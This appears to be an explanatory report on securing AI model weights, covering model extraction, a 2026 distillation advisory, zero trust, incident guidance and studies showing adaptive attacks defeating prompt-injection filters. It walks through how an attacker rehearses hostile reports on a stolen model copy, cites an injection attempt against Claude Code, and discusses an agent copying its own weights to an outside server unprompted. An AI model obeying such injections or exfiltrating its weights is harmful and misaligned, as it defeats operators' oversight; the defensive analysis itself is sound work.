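The x's are the features of the email, and the w's and b are the weights that the owner wants to keep secret. The attacker first sends an input in which every feature is 0. All the terms except b disappear, so the answer is b. He then sets only the first feature to 1, and the answer is w₁ + b, so he subtracts b to get w₁. He does the same for each of the other features and has every weight after d + 1 queries. For a filter with 100 features, that is 101 queries, which an ordinary customer could send in a few seconds.

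Suppose the owner follows the advice about minimal output and reports only "spam" or "not spam". The attacker then learns from each answer only whether the sum is above or below zero. He has to raise and lower a feature until he finds the point where the answer flips. Each query halves the remaining range, so about 20 queries narrow it by a factor of a million. Extracting the whole filter takes something like 2,000 queries, and he learns the weights only in proportion to one another, which is enough to predict every verdict. Returning less data means the attacker needs about twenty times as many queries, but it doesn't prevent the extraction.

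Large neural networks are much harder to extract. Nobody can extract the exact weights, partly because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every answer the same, so no series of queries can reveal the original order. Even the weaker task of building a model that always gives the same answers is NP-hard, according to research that NIST cites, which means that no known method solves every case in a practical amount of time. An attacker may be content with an imitation that usually gives similar answers. But an attacker who wants the actual weights of a large private model has to steal the files, so the storage controls in the 2024 sheet protect weights that he couldn't get by querying the model.

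NIST is not very confident in the defenses against extraction. Owners can limit the number of queries, look for suspicious ones, or design systems that leak less through side channels, but motivated attackers with enough resources can get around all of these. In its taxonomy, NIST says organizations should use them "with caution".

### The 2026 advisory on distillation

NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) describes the largest known attempts to imitate models by querying them. The agencies accuse six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of drawing billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of requests since at least late 2024. They say the Chinese government probably knew.

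Distillation is also an everyday technique. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes it as a cheap way to pass skills from one model to another and notes that having both legitimate and adversarial uses makes its misuse hard to handle. The agencies object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of the American companies' terms. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that hide the sender's identity, and through a gray market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which get around the ban on customers from certain countries. When a provider blocked one path, their software automatically switched to another.

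Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models from which DeepSeek drew training data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so DeepSeek can't have used either to train the R1 it published in early 2025. The agencies may mean later versions. The list for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, so Moonshot could have downloaded and run that model without disguised accounts. These oddities don't undermine the general claim, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists for claims about individual models.

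According to the advisory, the copiers gain skills in reasoning, software engineering, mathematics, legal work and acting as an agent. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) points out that copying could also save the companies part of the cost of developing such skills themselves. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the data obtained this way. According to Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*, the wider harm is that better Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities for use against the United States and its allies. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that Chinese developers can keep the gains from each generation of American models they distill.

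The copiers do not get the original weights or all of the original model's abilities. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in an April memorandum that the foreign companies can't replicate the full capabilities of the American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports from the same memorandum that the copies can still look comparable on selected benchmarks and can lack the original's security measures.

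The imitations could also help someone attack the port agency's model. If the agency's vendor keeps the weights secret, an attacker needs a substitute to practice on, and attacks seem to transfer better from a model that was distilled from the target. Some of the six companies publish their weights, so an attacker could download a model that someone else had distilled from the target at great expense. How much this would help is uncertain, because these companies drew on several American models at once and also trained on a lot of other data, so the resemblance to any one of those models may be weak. Someone would have to test how well attacks transfer for each model.

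### Countermeasures against copying by query

NSA, CISA and FBI ask American AI companies to take three actions at once: detect suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share information with other providers. The details appear in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The signs of a campaign include:

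- use around the clock, with none of the pauses that people take;
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately;
- groups of accounts that behave in a coordinated way;
- sudden changes in the data that identify a user.

These signs are suited to detecting someone who needs billions of tokens. An attacker who wants to get one hostile report past one assistant needs far fewer. He might try a few hundred wordings through an ordinary paid account over several weeks, and his usage would look like any busy customer's.

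When a provider suspects distillation, it can make its answers less useful as training material without making them wrong. It can shorten the reasoning it shows, reach the correct result by a different path each time, or vary the style. It can also send the suspect to a weaker model without telling him. This might unintentionally hinder someone practicing for an attack, because he would be testing his prompts on a different model from the one he meant to attack. But copiers check whether a provider has begun to tamper with its answers, using what the advisory describes as "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks".

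Providers will also misjudge some customers. An automated agent at a government office may match several of the signs because it runs all night at high volume from a new account. If the provider quietly moved it to a weaker model, the office would be relying on a model it had not chosen or tested. The agencies recommend that providers tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's responses. Help Net Security mentions no similar notice for ordinary customers, who would struggle to detect the change themselves.

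The agencies also suggest differential privacy, in the form of controlled noise in the model's outputs. NIST's taxonomy differs from the advisory, at least in emphasis. NIST writes that differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it is meant to protect the training data and not the model. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single record, but someone copying the model wants the general pattern, which the method is designed to preserve.

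Noise can still slow the attacker down. In the spam filter example, if every reported score carries an independent random error, he must send the same query 100 times and average the answers to reduce the error to a tenth. The owner can prevent this by giving the same noisy answer every time, but the attacker can then send many slightly different queries. More noise also makes the answers worse for honest users, which is why the agencies advise combining it with query rate limits and monitoring.

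A final suggestion is further training to make the model resist prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Copiers use both to make models reveal reasoning that the provider hides, as ExecutiveGov notes in its summary. According to the advisory, MiniMax tried injections to convince Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, that it was a MiniMax product. This training is the only countermeasure that would still have some effect against an attacker who already has the weights, because it changes how the model behaves rather than who can access it. However, the attacker could look for ways around it on his own copy without the provider watching.

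### Duties in US law and policy

The 2024 sheet and the 2026 advisory are both recommendations. The national security memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, is binding on officials. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, it directs the defense secretary, the head of NSA and others to work with "willing private-sector companies" to develop protocols for protecting the most advanced models from theft and replication. Companies can decline to take part. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex within 90 days, which may contain stricter requirements.

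In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them. Sanctions might deter a company that hopes to sell its products abroad, but they are unlikely to deter an intelligence service that wants to practice on a stolen model in secret.

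An organization that holds weights may already have duties under rules that don't mention them. For example, if the port agency fine-tuned its model on classified reports, the weights might reproduce parts of those reports, and the agency would presumably have to treat them as classified. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the agency relies mainly on its contract. NSA advises organizations to consider the security of the deployment environment when they draw up contracts for AI products. For third-party data, it also suggests contract terms based on two of CISA's performance goals, which cover how suppliers report incidents and vulnerabilities, but it doesn't extend that suggestion to weights. Without a reporting term that covers weights, a vendor might never tell the agency that somebody had stolen the model behind its assistant, and the agency would go on trusting a model that an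 attacker was already studying.

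## Assuming a breach and assuming the model is known

The April 2024 sheet has no steps for stolen weights, but in it NSA advises organizations to adopt a zero trust mindset, "which assumes a breach is inevitable or has already occurred". An intruder in the network and a stolen copy of the model are different problems, though an agency that follows this advice might think it has prepared for both.

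### What "assume breach" covers

Assuming a breach means designing a network as though an intruder were already inside it. Older designs relied mainly on the outer firewall, and a computer behind it could reach many others without further checks. Under zero trust, every request must pass a check, including requests from inside the network. After stating this assumption, NSA advises building the means to identify compromises quickly and contain them. It also recommends ongoing "compromise assessments", or searches for signs of an intruder, on devices that perform critical services or that administrators use for privileged access.

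NSA applied the same assumption to operational technology in October 2026, in *Hardening Department of War Critical Operational Technology Environments with Zero Trust Principles*. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the approach requires continuous verification of users, devices, workflows and communications. According to ExecutiveGov, it should protect against unauthorized access, lateral movement (an intruder moving from one machine to others) and persistence (an intruder staying after someone tries to remove him). All three concern where an intruder is in a network and what he can reach from there.

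The known-model assumption is the design premise that the adversary already has the weights of the deployed model, whether or not he has breached the network. A breach doesn't necessarily expose the weights, since an intruder could spend months on the port agency's mail server without reaching the vault that holds them. The author of the hostile report could also have a complete copy of the model without ever connecting to the agency's network.

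The adversary could also have stolen that copy from somebody else. If a vendor supplies the same model to twenty agencies and each runs it on its own servers, a thief who steals it from one has the model that all twenty use. The other nineteen would find no evidence of the theft on their own networks, however thoroughly they searched.

Zero trust checks may not stop the hostile report either. The analyst who opens it has logged in properly, her laptop passes its security checks, and the application has permission to search internal files and draft emails, so the hostile instruction arrives inside a legitimate request. Verifying workflows could help if the agency defined them narrowly enough, for example by treating any email that sends the inspection schedule to a new outside address as a violation.

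The two problems also last for different lengths of time. An intruder loses access when the agency evicts him, and a stolen password stops working when its owner changes it. Nobody can recall a copied model, so it remains useful to the attacker at least until the agency stops running the original. In operational technology, this could take years. MeriTalk reports NSA's warning that older and mission-specific equipment may not support the controls common in office networks. If owners also rarely update this equipment, a model built into a crane's control system might stay the same for a decade.

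The isolated vault in NSA's sheet is meant to protect the weights even if an intruder breaches the rest of the network. An organization can consistently assume that its network has been breached and that the vault is intact. It would also be reasonable to infer from an assumed breach that the intruder has found the weights, but NSA doesn't make that inference in the sheet. The vault doesn't help if the developer has published the weights or another customer has lost them.

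The worst case for the agency is an attacker who has both a stolen copy of the model and a foothold in the network. NSA warns that advanced actors often combine several methods, and the foothold would give the attacker much of what the copy alone does not. He might find the assistant's system prompt in an old message on the mail server, then send the hostile report from a colleague's account.

### Which controls still work

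A control remains useful against someone who has the weights if it depends on something they didn't get with the weights. The table sorts eight common controls on that basis. Seven are in the 2024 sheet, and the eighth, query limits, is in NIST's taxonomy and the September 2026 advisory on distillation.

| Control | Does it still work once the attacker has the weights? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the stored weights | No | He already has a readable copy. |
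| Returning minimal output | Hardly | His copy shows him every probability and lets him calculate gradients. |
| Limiting queries | Hardly | He can query his copy as often as his hardware allows. |
| Alerts on repeated probing | Hardly | He does the probing on his own machine. |
| Input filters | Partly | A filter is usually a separate program, which he may or may not have. |
| Signed model files | Yes | Signing a file takes a private key, which isn't in the weights. |
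| Sandboxing the model | Yes | The sandbox limits what the model's server can reach, whatever the model outputs. |
| Access controls on files and tools | Yes | Ordinary software checks the permissions, and knowing the weights doesn't change them. |

The controls at the top of the table are still worth having after a theft. Encryption protects the next version of the model and any fine-tuned version the attacker didn't steal. Query limits and alerts still help if the attacker has no copy of some component, such as the system prompt or the filter, and has to test it on the live system.

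Signed model files protect against a different attack, in which someone replaces the model with an altered copy. The publisher calculates a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. NSA recommends signatures and checksums to confirm where each file came from and that nobody has altered it. A thief could retrain his copy to obey a secret phrase and try to put it on the agency's server, but he couldn't sign it as the publisher. A checksum without a signature gives less protection, because anyone can calculate a new one for an altered file. It works only if the agency keeps the original value where the thief can't replace it, and NSA suggests a secure vault. Neither measure stops a hostile report that works on the genuine model.

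Input filters are the hardest row to judge. NSA advises organizations to validate and sanitize all input data, and gives prompt injection as an example of what this should catch. If the deploying agency wrote its own filter and kept it on a separate machine, a thief who took only the model's weights has to guess how the filter works. If the filter is a program that anyone can download, the thief may have the same one. Some organizations ask the main model whether a document contains hidden instructions, in which case the thief already has the filter except for the wording of the question.

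Sandboxing and access controls depend least on secrecy, but they enforce only the limits someone has set. If the assistant has permission to open the inspection schedule and send email, an attacker whose injection succeeds can use both permissions without bypassing either control.

### The arithmetic of private rehearsal

Suppose the agency's filter stops 98 percent of hostile wordings, and the attacker has a copy of the filter as well as the model. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is:

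P = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

A single attempt has a 2 percent chance of success. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. That chance passes 50 percent at 35 attempts and 99 percent at 228. If each attempt takes ten seconds on the attacker's own hardware, he can make 228 of them in under 40 minutes.

A much better filter would delay the adversary only a little. If it stopped 99.8 percent of wordings, he would need 1,000 attempts to have roughly the same 87 percent chance of success, which would take less than three hours. He wouldn't have to write them all himself. Adversaries already use AI to develop exploits faster, according to ExecutiveGov's account of the October zero trust sheet.

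If the attacker has no copy of the system, he has to try his wordings on the live one, where the agency blocks him after three failures. With a 2 percent chance of success per attempt, his overall chance is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 percent. The same filter protects the agency better than it would against an attacker with a copy, because the agency notices his failures and stops him.

Defenders don't notice an attacker's failed attempts on a private copy of the model, because their alerts depend on records that only the deployed system makes. NSA tells organizations to log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and to watch for frequent or repetitive inputs, which could be signs of an automated attack. But the agency using the deployed system has no record of the attacker until the finished report arrives, and a single document won't trigger an alert for repeated inputs.

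The agency can still look for the consequences of a successful attack. NSA recommends software that learns how users and machines normally behave and flags unusual behavior. If an assistant that has never opened the inspection schedule copies it into an email, the software should flag it. The agency could also plant a false schedule that no legitimate task requires and treat any attempt to open it as a sign of a possible attack. The attacker can't learn from the weights which schedule is false, but someone inside the agency could tell him.

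### Having the model without the filter

The 87 percent figure depends on the attacker being able to practice against the filter, but often he will have access only to the model. Suppose that one wording in ten persuades the model, one in fifty passes the filter, and the two outcomes are independent.

- With neither copy, each report he sends has a chance of 1/10 × 1/50, or 0.2 percent.
- With the weights alone, he sends only wordings that he knows persuade the model, so the chance rises to 2 percent.
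- With the filter as well, he sends only wordings that pass both, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the system prompt and from randomness in the model's answers.

Stealing the weights makes each report ten times as likely to work, and also stealing the filter could multiply that likelihood by up to fifty, so the small filter is the more valuable secret in this example. The example treats the filter and the model as unrelated, which real ones aren't. A bluntly worded command may be more likely both to persuade the model and to set off the filter, in which case the attacker would have to search longer for a wording that persuades the model without setting off the filter.

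He can also use the copy to find wording that works reliably. Many applications let the model choose among likely words partly by chance, so the same report may succeed on one run and fail on the next. He can run each promising wording a hundred times on the copy and send the one that worked most often.

### Where the independence assumption fails

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, like rolls of a die. Real attempts differ in two ways, one of which would raise the answer and the other lower it.

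Attempts can resemble one another, and if the filter blocks every document that contains a certain phrase, a hundred reports with that phrase will all fail. Suppose there are many styles of hostile wording. In one style out of ten, each attempt has a 20 percent chance of passing the filter, and in the rest it has none. The average is still 2 percent. An attacker who makes all 100 attempts in a single style succeeds about 10 percent of the time, because he has to have picked a style that works. If he makes ten attempts in each of ten styles, his chance rises to about 61 percent. So the formula overstates the danger from an attacker who doesn't vary his wording, and variety matters as much as the number of attempts.

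On the other hand, the formula understates the danger from an attacker who learns from his failures. He can see from his copy how close a failed wording came and change it accordingly, so his fiftieth attempt may be far better than his first. The 98 percent figure may also come from a test with a fixed collection of known attacks, and the filter could do much worse against wordings designed to defeat it.

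An agency therefore shouldn't treat 87 percent as a forecast, but the calculation shows that a filter's success rate means little without the number of attempts an attacker can make. The agency can no longer control that number once the attacker has copies of everything he needs to beat.

### Incident guidance and stolen weights

CISA's January 2025 playbook for collaboration on AI cybersecurity is mainly about how companies and agencies share information on incidents. After a theft of weights, a shared report could be valuable to others running the same model, who may have no way of finding out for themselves. But they would still have to decide whether to retest, restrict or replace the model.

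*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May, quotes the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls for adding AI to existing incident-response doctrine so that AI failures disrupt critical services as little as possible. Theft of a model's weights doesn't fit that description well, because the agency's own model keeps working normally afterwards.

Robert Saul, who manages a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, spoke at the same workshop. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published, he describes a traditional incident plan as having four phases and writes that each "requires rethinking" when the asset under attack is a model. For the port agency's stolen weights, the rethinking might go like this:

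- **Preparation:** The agency evaluates a second model in advance, so that it can switch quickly.
- **Detection and analysis:** Investigators establish which version the thief took, and whether he also has the system prompt and the filter.
- **Containment, eradication and recovery:** The agency can evict the thief, but his copy is out of reach. It can withdraw the assistant's access to the inspection schedule until testers who hold the weights have attacked the system.
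- **Post-incident activity:** The agency records that an adversary has the model, so that nobody later designs a system that relies on its secrecy.

Steps like these fall outside NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), whose ten voluntary practices, from preparation to reporting, concern agents that act without instruction. The document defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it.

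That definition excludes both parts of the port example. A person who steals the weights isn't an agent acting on its own. When the hostile report later makes the assistant email the schedule, the assistant is following an adversary's instructions, and NIST, NSA and CISA say they don't treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. They also say that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The theft is therefore a cybersecurity incident, for which the agencies already have general guidance.

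The practices do cover one way the weights could leak. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. If an agent in a test copies its own weights to an outside server without being told to, the developer should, according to the summary in National Law Review, shut down the agent's activity, pause similar agents, revoke any credentials the agent accessed, and rebuild from verified baselines, including verified weights. Before restarting, the developer should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

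These are sensible steps for regaining control of the agent, but they leave the developer running the same model, and the copy may still be on the outside server for someone to find. "Verified" weights are unaltered, but someone else may have a copy of them. The practices also call for preserving the weights and intermediate checkpoints as evidence where the investigation needs them, which is reasonable but gives the developer more copies to guard.

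Some of the practices would help against an attacker who knows the model, though the agencies wrote them for another purpose. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to design controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. That expectation concerns the agent's skill rather than an attacker's knowledge, but in both cases the designer can't count on a weakness going unnoticed. The agencies also want investigators to cross-check key facts with models from outside the family of the model involved, National Law Review reports. An agency could likewise build its input filter on a model from outside the deployed model's family, which would make the filter harder for a thief to practice against than one built on the stolen model.

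National Law Review expects the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. If so, a vendor could meet the benchmark without a plan for customers whose model an outsider has copied. NSA's recent publications don't obviously provide such a plan. Of the fifteen newest titles on NSA's list of advisories, dated July to November 2026, only the October practices and the advisory on distillation are about AI models.

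According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to update its general incident response guide, SP 800-61, and is considering adding a section on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems. Related guidance would cover incidents involving models, training data and the supply chain. Workshop participants asked for a clear division of responsibilities among vendors and other partners. If a model's weights are stolen, someone has to tell every organization that runs the model, and only the vendor is likely to know who they all are.

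## Testing a defense against an attacker who knows it

If the port agency's figure of 98 percent comes from a fixed collection of known injections, it is a poor guide to how well the filter would do against a thief who writes his attack specifically for it.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker builds with knowledge of the defense it must defeat. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adds that the attacker starts work only after the defender has completely specified the defense, and is restricted only by the threat model, which states what the attacker can know and change. If the defender then modifies the defense, the old test no longer counts, and someone has to attack the new version.

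### Knowing the model and knowing the defense

Vassilev and colleagues classify adaptive attacks as white-box, but an attacker can know only the model or only the defense.

A thief might copy the agency's weights without learning that the agency also runs a filter. Athalye and colleagues studied a similar case, in which the attacker knew the image classifier but didn't know that a detector was checking for manipulated pictures. Even against this attacker, the detector missed manipulated pictures that the classifier got wrong with high confidence.

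Another attacker might learn from a procurement notice which defense the agency bought but have no access to the model's weights, which the vendor keeps on its own servers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how much knowledge of a defense helps an attacker. They attacked MELON, a defense against prompt injection that runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the model issues the same tool command both times, the command probably came from the document the model was processing, not from the user. The attack, an automated search that needs no gradients, succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about how MELON works. With full knowledge of the published method and code, it succeeded 95 percent of the time, eliminating about four fifths of the remaining failures.

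A useful test report therefore states whether the testers had the weights and, separately, whether they knew the defense.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Researchers measure a classifier's resistance to attack by its robust accuracy, which is its accuracy when every input is the worst one the rules permit. For n test pictures xᵢ with correct categories yᵢ, a classifier f, and changes δ no larger than ε:

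robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, a picture counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every permitted change.

Nobody can try every change, so testers run an attack that picks one change for each picture. The attack may miss a change that would cause an error, so the measured accuracy is at least as high as the robust accuracy and may be far higher. If an attack leaves 80 of 100 pictures correctly classified, robust accuracy on those pictures could be anywhere from zero to 80 percent.

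Running several attacks lowers the estimate of accuracy if testers combine the results properly. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 40 of 100 pictures and another fools it on 40 others. Each attack alone leaves accuracy at 60 percent, but an attacker who uses whichever one works on each picture reduces it to 20 percent. Athalye and colleagues advise testers to take the best attack for each picture before averaging.

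Nasr and colleagues also point out that the attacker's task is easier than the defender's, because the attacker has to find only one way around a defense to show that it fails, while the defender has to show that there isn't one. They conclude that the best outcome for a defense in an experiment is a failure to prove that it is broken.

An attack can also fail because the testers did it badly, and Athalye and colleagues list some checks for this. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the ship with a truck. An attacker with the weights should do at least as well as one without them. Random guessing shouldn't find successful changes that a gradient-based attack misses, and a larger ε should raise the success rate. An agency can ask its vendor about these checks without understanding how the attack works.

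For language models, researchers usually report the attack's success rate instead of the remaining accuracy, so the measured figure is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. There is also no natural equivalent of ε, because whoever writes the port report can write anything an analyst would accept as a report, and nobody has a formula for what an analyst would accept.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

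The idea of testing against an informed enemy is much older than machine learning. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, published six rules for military ciphers. Two of them were that the system shouldn't require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands, and that the correspondents must be able to change the key at will. Kerckhoffs's principle, in its modern form, is that a cipher should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

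The security researcher Steven Bellovin wrote in 2009 that a former official of NSA's National Computer Security Center had told him the standard assumption there was that serial number 1 of any new device went to the Kremlin.

The principle is practical because many people and machines share a cipher's design, which makes it likely to leak and expensive to replace, whereas users can quickly change a short key. Governments still keep some ciphers secret as an extra layer of protection, which the principle allows as long as the cipher would remain secure if exposed. By the same reasoning, NSA's advice to lock up model weights is sound if the system would remain safe without that secrecy.

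Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs when they assume an attacker who knows the design of a defense and has plenty of computing power. The rest of his principle, that only the key must stay secret, is harder to apply to AI because someone has to define what counts as the key.

### What is the key of a neural network?

The weights are the obvious thing for a defender to keep secret, since owners already restrict access to them. Athalye and colleagues allow this, but they think a credible threat model should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model.

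Weights make a poor key, however. A strong cipher key takes up 32 bytes, and its owner can replace it by generating new random numbers. The agency's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and replacing them means training or buying another model. An attacker can also benefit from having only approximately the right weights, since an attack developed on last year's model may well work on this year's. A codebreaker gets no comparable help from last year's key or from one that is nearly correct.

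Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input are a better candidate, because they are easy to change and nobody has to store them. One defense that Athalye and colleagues tested resized each picture by a random amount and added random padding, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. Its developers reported 32.8 percent accuracy under their strongest attack and considered an attack on a much wider range of patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Some changes to a picture fool the classifier under nearly every pattern, so they didn't have to guess which one the system would use.

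A third possibility is a secret hidden in a prompt. Data Sentinel, another defense against prompt injection, asks a detector model to repeat a secret string and ignore the document that follows. If the model fails to repeat the string, the document presumably contained instructions that distracted it. The string is short and easy to change, so it is the closest thing here to a cipher key. Nasr and colleagues got past the defense in every case, apparently without needing to learn the string.

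A key protects a message because someone without it can do little better than guess. Nobody has shown that any part of a neural network works like that. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs (proofs that hold against unlimited computing power), and they say that modern cryptography often does. This overstates cryptography's guarantees somewhat, since most everyday ciphers depend on calculations that would take too long by any known method. Still, breaking a good cipher would take more computing power than exists, whereas Nasr and colleagues are concerned with defenses that a cluster of processors might break in a day.

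Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason for the port agency not to rely on keeping the model secret, but it doesn't provide a small secret inside the model to rely on instead. The system's real keys, such as passwords and signing keys, are in the software around the model.

### Broken defenses for image classifiers

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at a leading conference in 2018 whose developers claimed they withstood white-box attackers. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients. These defenses kept attackers from using the gradient to find small changes that fooled the classifier, but the changes still existed and could be found by other methods. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other one partly.

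One of the seven defenses changed how the classifier represents brightness. Its developers combined it with adversarial training (training the model on attacked pictures with their correct labels) and reported 80 percent accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30 percent. Adversarial training alone gave 47 percent accuracy under the same limit on changes, so adding the new defense had made the classifier easier to fool. The two defenses that didn't obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, and the researchers couldn't push their accuracy below what the developers had claimed.

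*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defenses whose developers tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the newer defenses were actually stronger, the researchers chose thirteen that had passed peer review at major conferences, each illustrating a different idea. They reported on every defense they had chosen, and they circumvented all thirteen.

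One team designed a network to have useless gradients and reported 50.0 percent accuracy under attack when it combined the network with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0.16 percent. Another team claimed its defense detected 71.4 percent of manipulated pictures, but an adapted attack reduced detection to zero. A third defense used so much randomness that it misclassified unaltered pictures 5 to 10 percent of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the defense misclassified it.

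Nearly all of the developers had tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack that someone else designed for an earlier defense. Some had relied on attacks transferred from a separately trained model. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can't disprove a claim of, say, 40 percent robust accuracy. An agency should consider this limit if a vendor's testers had only a substitute for the deployed model.

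Nicholas Carlini is an author of both papers and of the 2025 study of language models, so much of this record comes from one circle of researchers who are unusually skilled at breaking defenses. That gives little reason to doubt the results. The 2018 and 2020 teams released their code, and in 2020 the developers of every defense but one acknowledged that the attacks worked (the developers of the remaining defense didn't reply). Tramèr and colleagues also say that some of the underlying techniques may have merit and that they are criticizing the testing.

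### Broken defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues repeated the exercise with twelve defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks. For most of these, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack not adapted to the defense.

| Kind of defense | Number tested | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
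|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 3 | Adds wording that keeps the model on the intended task or discourages harmful answers | Above 95% for all three |
| Training | 3 | Trains the model further on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | 4 | Runs a separate detector on inputs or outputs | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Secret knowledge | 2 | Runs a check that depends on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% to 95% for MELON |

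The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against two of the prompting defenses, which stayed the same between the two tests while the attacker changed.

The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario despite having limited information about the systems. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time and the participants as a group 100 percent. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs find attacks far better than people do.

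The percentages aren't a ranking of the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one on tasks like those its developers had used and chose whichever attack seemed most promising. They also put no tight limit on computing power, and for the filters they let the attacking program see the detector's confidence in each verdict. The port report's author gets no such feedback from the live assistant. He would have it if he had copies of the model and the filter, so these results come closest to describing an attacker with both.

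Having the weights helped less than one might expect. Nasr and colleagues think gradient-based attacks on text are still unreliable, and they generally recommend methods that work directly with the wording. For those methods, a private copy of the model is useful mainly because it allows unlimited attempts.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers monitors for Google's models, cites the study as evidence that attackers who know a defense can bypass most existing guardrails. Some newer defenses are also tested more rigorously. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a way to train models to resist jailbreaks and injections. The researchers trained a separate attacking model against each combination of model and defense, and report that the defensive training reduced the success of attacks on the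 open-weight models they tested. They acknowledge that others have published stronger attacks. Their results measure the defense only against the attackers they trained, so a better one might still get through.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that attacked nine defensive setups for hundreds of rounds, learning from each response. Over more than 20,000 attacks, every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested with their default safety settings, each revealed every secret the researchers had embedded. The one defense that held used ordinary application code to check each response before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

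Those 15,000 attempts aren't independent draws from the attacks the system will face, because the next attacker may have an idea that the testing program never tried. If they were, the true leak rate would very probably be below 0.02 percent. The task may also have suited the defense, since searching a response for a known secret is fairly easy. If the port agency checked every outgoing email for lines from the inspection schedule, it would catch a direct copy but might miss a paraphrase.

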